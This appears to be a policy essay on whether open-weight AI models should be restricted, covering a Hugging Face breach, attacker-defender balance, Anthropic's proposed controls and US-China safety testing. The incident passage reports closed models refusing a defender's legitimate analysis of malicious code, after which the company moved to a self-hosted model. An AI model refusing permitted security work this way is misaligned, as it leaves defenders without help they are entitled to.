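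One argument against restricting open weights is that outsiders would be unable to inspect the systems they depend on. Signatories to an open letter say that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). With the weights, independent researchers can study what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Even AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, needs them for some of its research on how models work.

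According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories also expect open-weight models to increase competition in hosting, chips and applications. They say a customer can use a small, cheap model for simple work and save the most advanced ones for difficult problems.

Open weights also protect privacy, because a hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers. It can also go on using the same version of a model for years.

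The broadest argument for open weights is that they spread power more widely. If only a few companies control the most capable AI, they can decide who may use it, which topics are off limits and how much it costs. Governments can pressure those companies, and one failure or order can affect millions of people. Open weights let many more people build on the technology without asking permission. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice the previous year's count, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

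The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of openness their best practical example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, leading closed models blocked the analysis because their safeguards could not tell a defender examining malicious code from an attacker writing it.

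Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials and the attacker's data also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

### Whether openness favours defenders

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. He thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

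Attackers also need only one way in, while defenders must protect every part of a system. Zhang points out that defenders need more reliable AI, because a tool that makes occasional mistakes can still help an attacker who tries many times, but it may be too risky to run in a hospital or power station. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

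Both sides are probably right about different targets. A browser company can fix a flaw on millions of computers with one automatic update, so a better model may help it more than its attackers. A hospital with old equipment may know about a flaw for years without being able to fix it. Defence looks even harder in biology. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years even in the best case.

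Hugging Face's experience supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. The company writes that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face needed a model to examine evidence, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was months behind the best closed models. Keeping the newest attack skills out of open-weight models for another few months would have done the company little harm.

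A closed developer could also approve security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them. That would have prevented the blocked requests, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company and depend on its approval. Small organisations might struggle to get approved. Open-weight models would therefore remain valuable to defenders even if closed developers ran good access programmes.

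### Anthropic's targeted controls

Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It supports these controls instead:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping large-scale distillation of American models
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones

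Unlike most of these proposals, the controls on chips and distillation could slow the development of comparable foreign models. They do not need China's agreement, although Chinese companies can try to get around them. They affect both open and closed Chinese models, which fits Anthropic's main concern that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights.

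Mandatory tests would not cover foreign developers if only the United States required them, and Anthropic accepts that China would have to take part. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Testing rules could also favour large companies if they were expensive to follow. The exemption for weaker models would protect most start-ups and universities, but not a small company that built a very strong model.

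Anthropic has proposed testing whether open release adds risk. The company would benefit if its competitors slowed down, but the proposal is reasonable if an independent body runs the tests and the same rules apply to Anthropic.

### A common standard between the US and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks and can cooperate on narrow questions, but they have not agreed on when a developer may publish weights. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

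A treaty on open weights looks unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). China is more willing to regulate, but Webster notes that its rules for generative AI require the state to give equal weight to development and security. Chinese officials might resist a standard that slowed their companies while American companies kept stronger models private.

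Shared tests would be easier to agree on. AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, without a treaty or an order from Beijing. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency is speeding up work on safety standards. If Chinese and Western institutes used similar tests, developers could adopt the same practice before their governments signed an agreement.

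Biology is the best place for international cooperation to start. Anthropic believes China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because an outbreak would threaten it too. Under a modest agreement, each country would test its own companies' models, with online filters switched off, about a month before the companies publish the weights, and would warn the other if it found a serious danger. Neither would have to hand over its most sensitive test questions. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which safety institutes work with security agencies on secret information and share only the resulting guidance.

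Verification would be difficult, because a government could run an easy test or approve a dangerous model because its developer was commercially important. Once the weights were public, the other country could repeat the test and expose poor testing. That would be too late to stop the release, but a developer or government caught this way would have less credibility the next time.

At a rough guess, there is a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 both countries will require the same tests before anyone publishes the weights of a top model. A narrower public agreement, such as a promise to exchange warnings about biological risks, has perhaps a 35% chance.
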